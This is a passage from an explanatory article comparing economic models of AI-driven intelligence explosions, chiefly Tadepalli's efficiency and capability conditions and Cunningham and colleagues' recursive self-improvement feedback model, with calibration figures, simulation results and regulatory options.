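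Only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR chose them to test AI agents, not to represent the work of a research laboratory, where a project can take months. If the curve starts at one hour instead, k falls to 0.52 and the returns to capability fall to 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the returns fall to 0.5. So the capability condition can fail, but only if more than one input is unfavourable.

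Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, and this finding is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above one.

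The simulations draw the inputs independently, although the same research probably drives both the efficiency gains and the software share of horizon growth. If high values of one usually came with high values of the other, both conditions would hold together more often. They still couldn't hold together in more than 56% of simulations, because the efficiency condition held in only 56%.

For a long time, growth would also look much the same whether the return was just above one or just below it. At a return of 1.07, each doubling takes 4% less time than the last, so if the first takes a month, the first ten take about 8 months instead of 10. World Commerce Review says that explosive growth in the whole economy might likewise take decades to become apparent close to the threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless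 the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Tadepalli's equations don't include this delay. In practice a developer has to train and test each new model, although Eth and Davidson think better methods could keep shortening the training runs.

### The efficiency estimate

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in inference prices after adjusting for hardware, and a sixth to each of the others:

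| Source of the estimate | Efficiency growth | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training methods whose gains don't depend on scale | 0.09 | about 0.1 |

In the model, an explosion looks likely using the first estimate alone, since capability returns are well above one, but impossible using the last alone. Dropping the last estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others raises efficiency returns to about 1.26.

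The price estimate is closest to the right input for the model, but it includes savings from distillation and overtraining, and perhaps the effect of shrinking mark-ups. The 0.09 estimate is probably too low because it excludes the transformer entirely. A developer with a large, fixed stock of chips could still benefit from an invention that works best at large scale, but would miss the further gain from scaling up after the invention.

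*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates that loss with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability until efficiency equals training compute, after which they add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

The growth of research effort is also open to dispute. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies. Including the compute used for experiments raises g_R to about 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers grow by only about 23% a year, would raise efficiency returns to more than 4. The staff figures also start in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates go back to 2012.

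In the simulations, the rate of efficiency growth affects the outcome far more than any other input. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

### Assumptions behind the two conditions

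Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as efficiency. If a new model writes better code at the same cost, its efficiency has risen but its capability hasn't changed. Within each task, quantity can therefore still substitute for quality, which Tadepalli considers easier to accept there. That is reasonable for routine coding but less so for choosing what to research, where a thousand mediocre suggestions may not replace one good one. The growth model also has no separate term for superhuman judgement, which some forecasts expect to drive an explosion. The data cover less than Tadepalli's definition of efficiency, because they track the cost of reaching a fixed score and miss improvements beyond it. Efficiency growth as Tadepalli defines it may therefore be faster than 0.92.

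In the model, both margins also depend on one underlying level of technology, so they rise together in fixed proportion. Actual innovations are less even, and some, such as speculative decoding, improve only efficiency. A developer held back by efficiency could also move researchers to it from capability. Returns of 1.07 and 3.45 would give it good reason to do so, and the lower return would then rise.

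The model includes compute only as inference for AI researchers and leaves out experiments. If experiments are the real bottleneck, both conditions could hold without an explosion. The model also assumes a fixed amount of inference, which doesn't match the present. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI roughly quadrupled between June and late August 2026, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. A developer with a fixed number of chips can increase its researchers' inference for a while by taking chips from other work, and the resulting burst of progress could look self-sustaining.

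In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Anthropic says that AI able to design and develop its own successor isn't here yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If it does, the limit set by human-only tasks disappears and only the efficiency condition remains, as in Eth and Davidson's model. Tadepalli says that studying this case would require a different model.

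### Slowing efficiency or slowing capability

Tadepalli concludes from the calibration that a regulator could prevent an explosion by lowering either of the two returns to 1. Efficiency returns would have to fall by about 6%, and capability returns by about 71%. A regulator who only wanted to slow progress would also do better to start with efficiency, because the lower return determines the eventual pace.

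The 6% cut depends on an estimate of efficiency returns that could easily be wrong. If returns are 1.36, the necessary cut is 26%, and if they are 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval, it is 60%. The ranking of the two margins is more certain than the size of the cut.

A developer could also make up for lost efficiency with more chips, since both increase AI labour. If the chips available for AI research grew 3.3-fold a year, as world computing capacity does, and efficiency grew 2.5-fold, Tadepalli's figure, AI labour would grow 8.3-fold a year. Capping efficiency growth at the threshold would lower this only to 7.8-fold. The cap rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, so it would work only alongside limits on hardware.

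It is also unclear what the regulator would restrict. Efficiency in Tadepalli's sense includes doing the same tasks better, which most people would call capability. A rule that covered only the cost of a fixed quality of work would still allow those improvements. A broader rule would restrict much of the research that improves the best models, including new forms of attention. It would also hurt ordinary customers, who benefit from the same savings.

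The argument also concerns the long run, when AI does nearly all research. Before then, the tasks that only people can do may limit a developer. In the table of research capacity, a developer with 1,000 units of AI labour gets three times as much research done when AI can do 90% of the tasks rather than 50%. Slowing capability progress would hold that developer back far more than slowing efficiency progress.

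Some evidence suggests AI research is now in this position. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cheaper copies of those agents would have added little, because they could not find the remaining improvements. But this was one task, and the results for agents came from a single run.

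A regulator may also care more about what AI can do than about acceleration. If the main danger is a particular ability, such as planning a cyberattack, slower efficiency gains would make that ability more expensive to use but wouldn't stop a developer from creating it.

### A model in which the feedback loops add up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, came out six weeks before Tadepalli's paper. In their main model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if:

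**return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1**

For the first term, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of one, close to Tadepalli's 1.07. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of efficiency. The second term must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

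They estimate that each point adds about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Their estimate was for a different model, Mythos Preview. It is also probably too high, so the true return may be even further below the threshold.

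But the return per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. To meet the threshold of 15% a point over all 16 points, researchers would have to become about nine times as productive. Staff have since reported a 12-fold gain from Anthropic's most capable internal model. That would be enough over 16 points, but the model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8. If it scores 20 points above the starting model, the gain would have to be about 16-fold.

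The paper's figures also allow a second estimate. One more index point appears to help research as much as 15–30% more inference compute. If the figure is 30%, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. If it is 15%, even a developer that spent its whole research budget on AI labour would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the actual share. Whitfill and Cunningham call the paper's calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft.

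The below-threshold result is compatible with Tadepalli's because the two calibrations describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much better models help research now, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli asks what would happen once AI did almost all of it. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough later.

The papers disagree about whether efficiency is essential. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model with a separate term for inference efficiency and add its feedback to the feedback from capability. Cheaper inference can push the total over the threshold, but strong enough feedback from capability can do so without it. Tadepalli takes the lower of two returns, so cheaper or better AI labour is always necessary. The difference comes partly from definitions. An AI model that chooses better experiments at the same cost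 counts as more capable under Cunningham and colleagues' definition and more efficient under Tadepalli's.

Cunningham and colleagues also allow for temporary accelerations. If training depends on two equally expensive processes and AI research makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. They distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, while improving much more slowly at the work most customers pay for.
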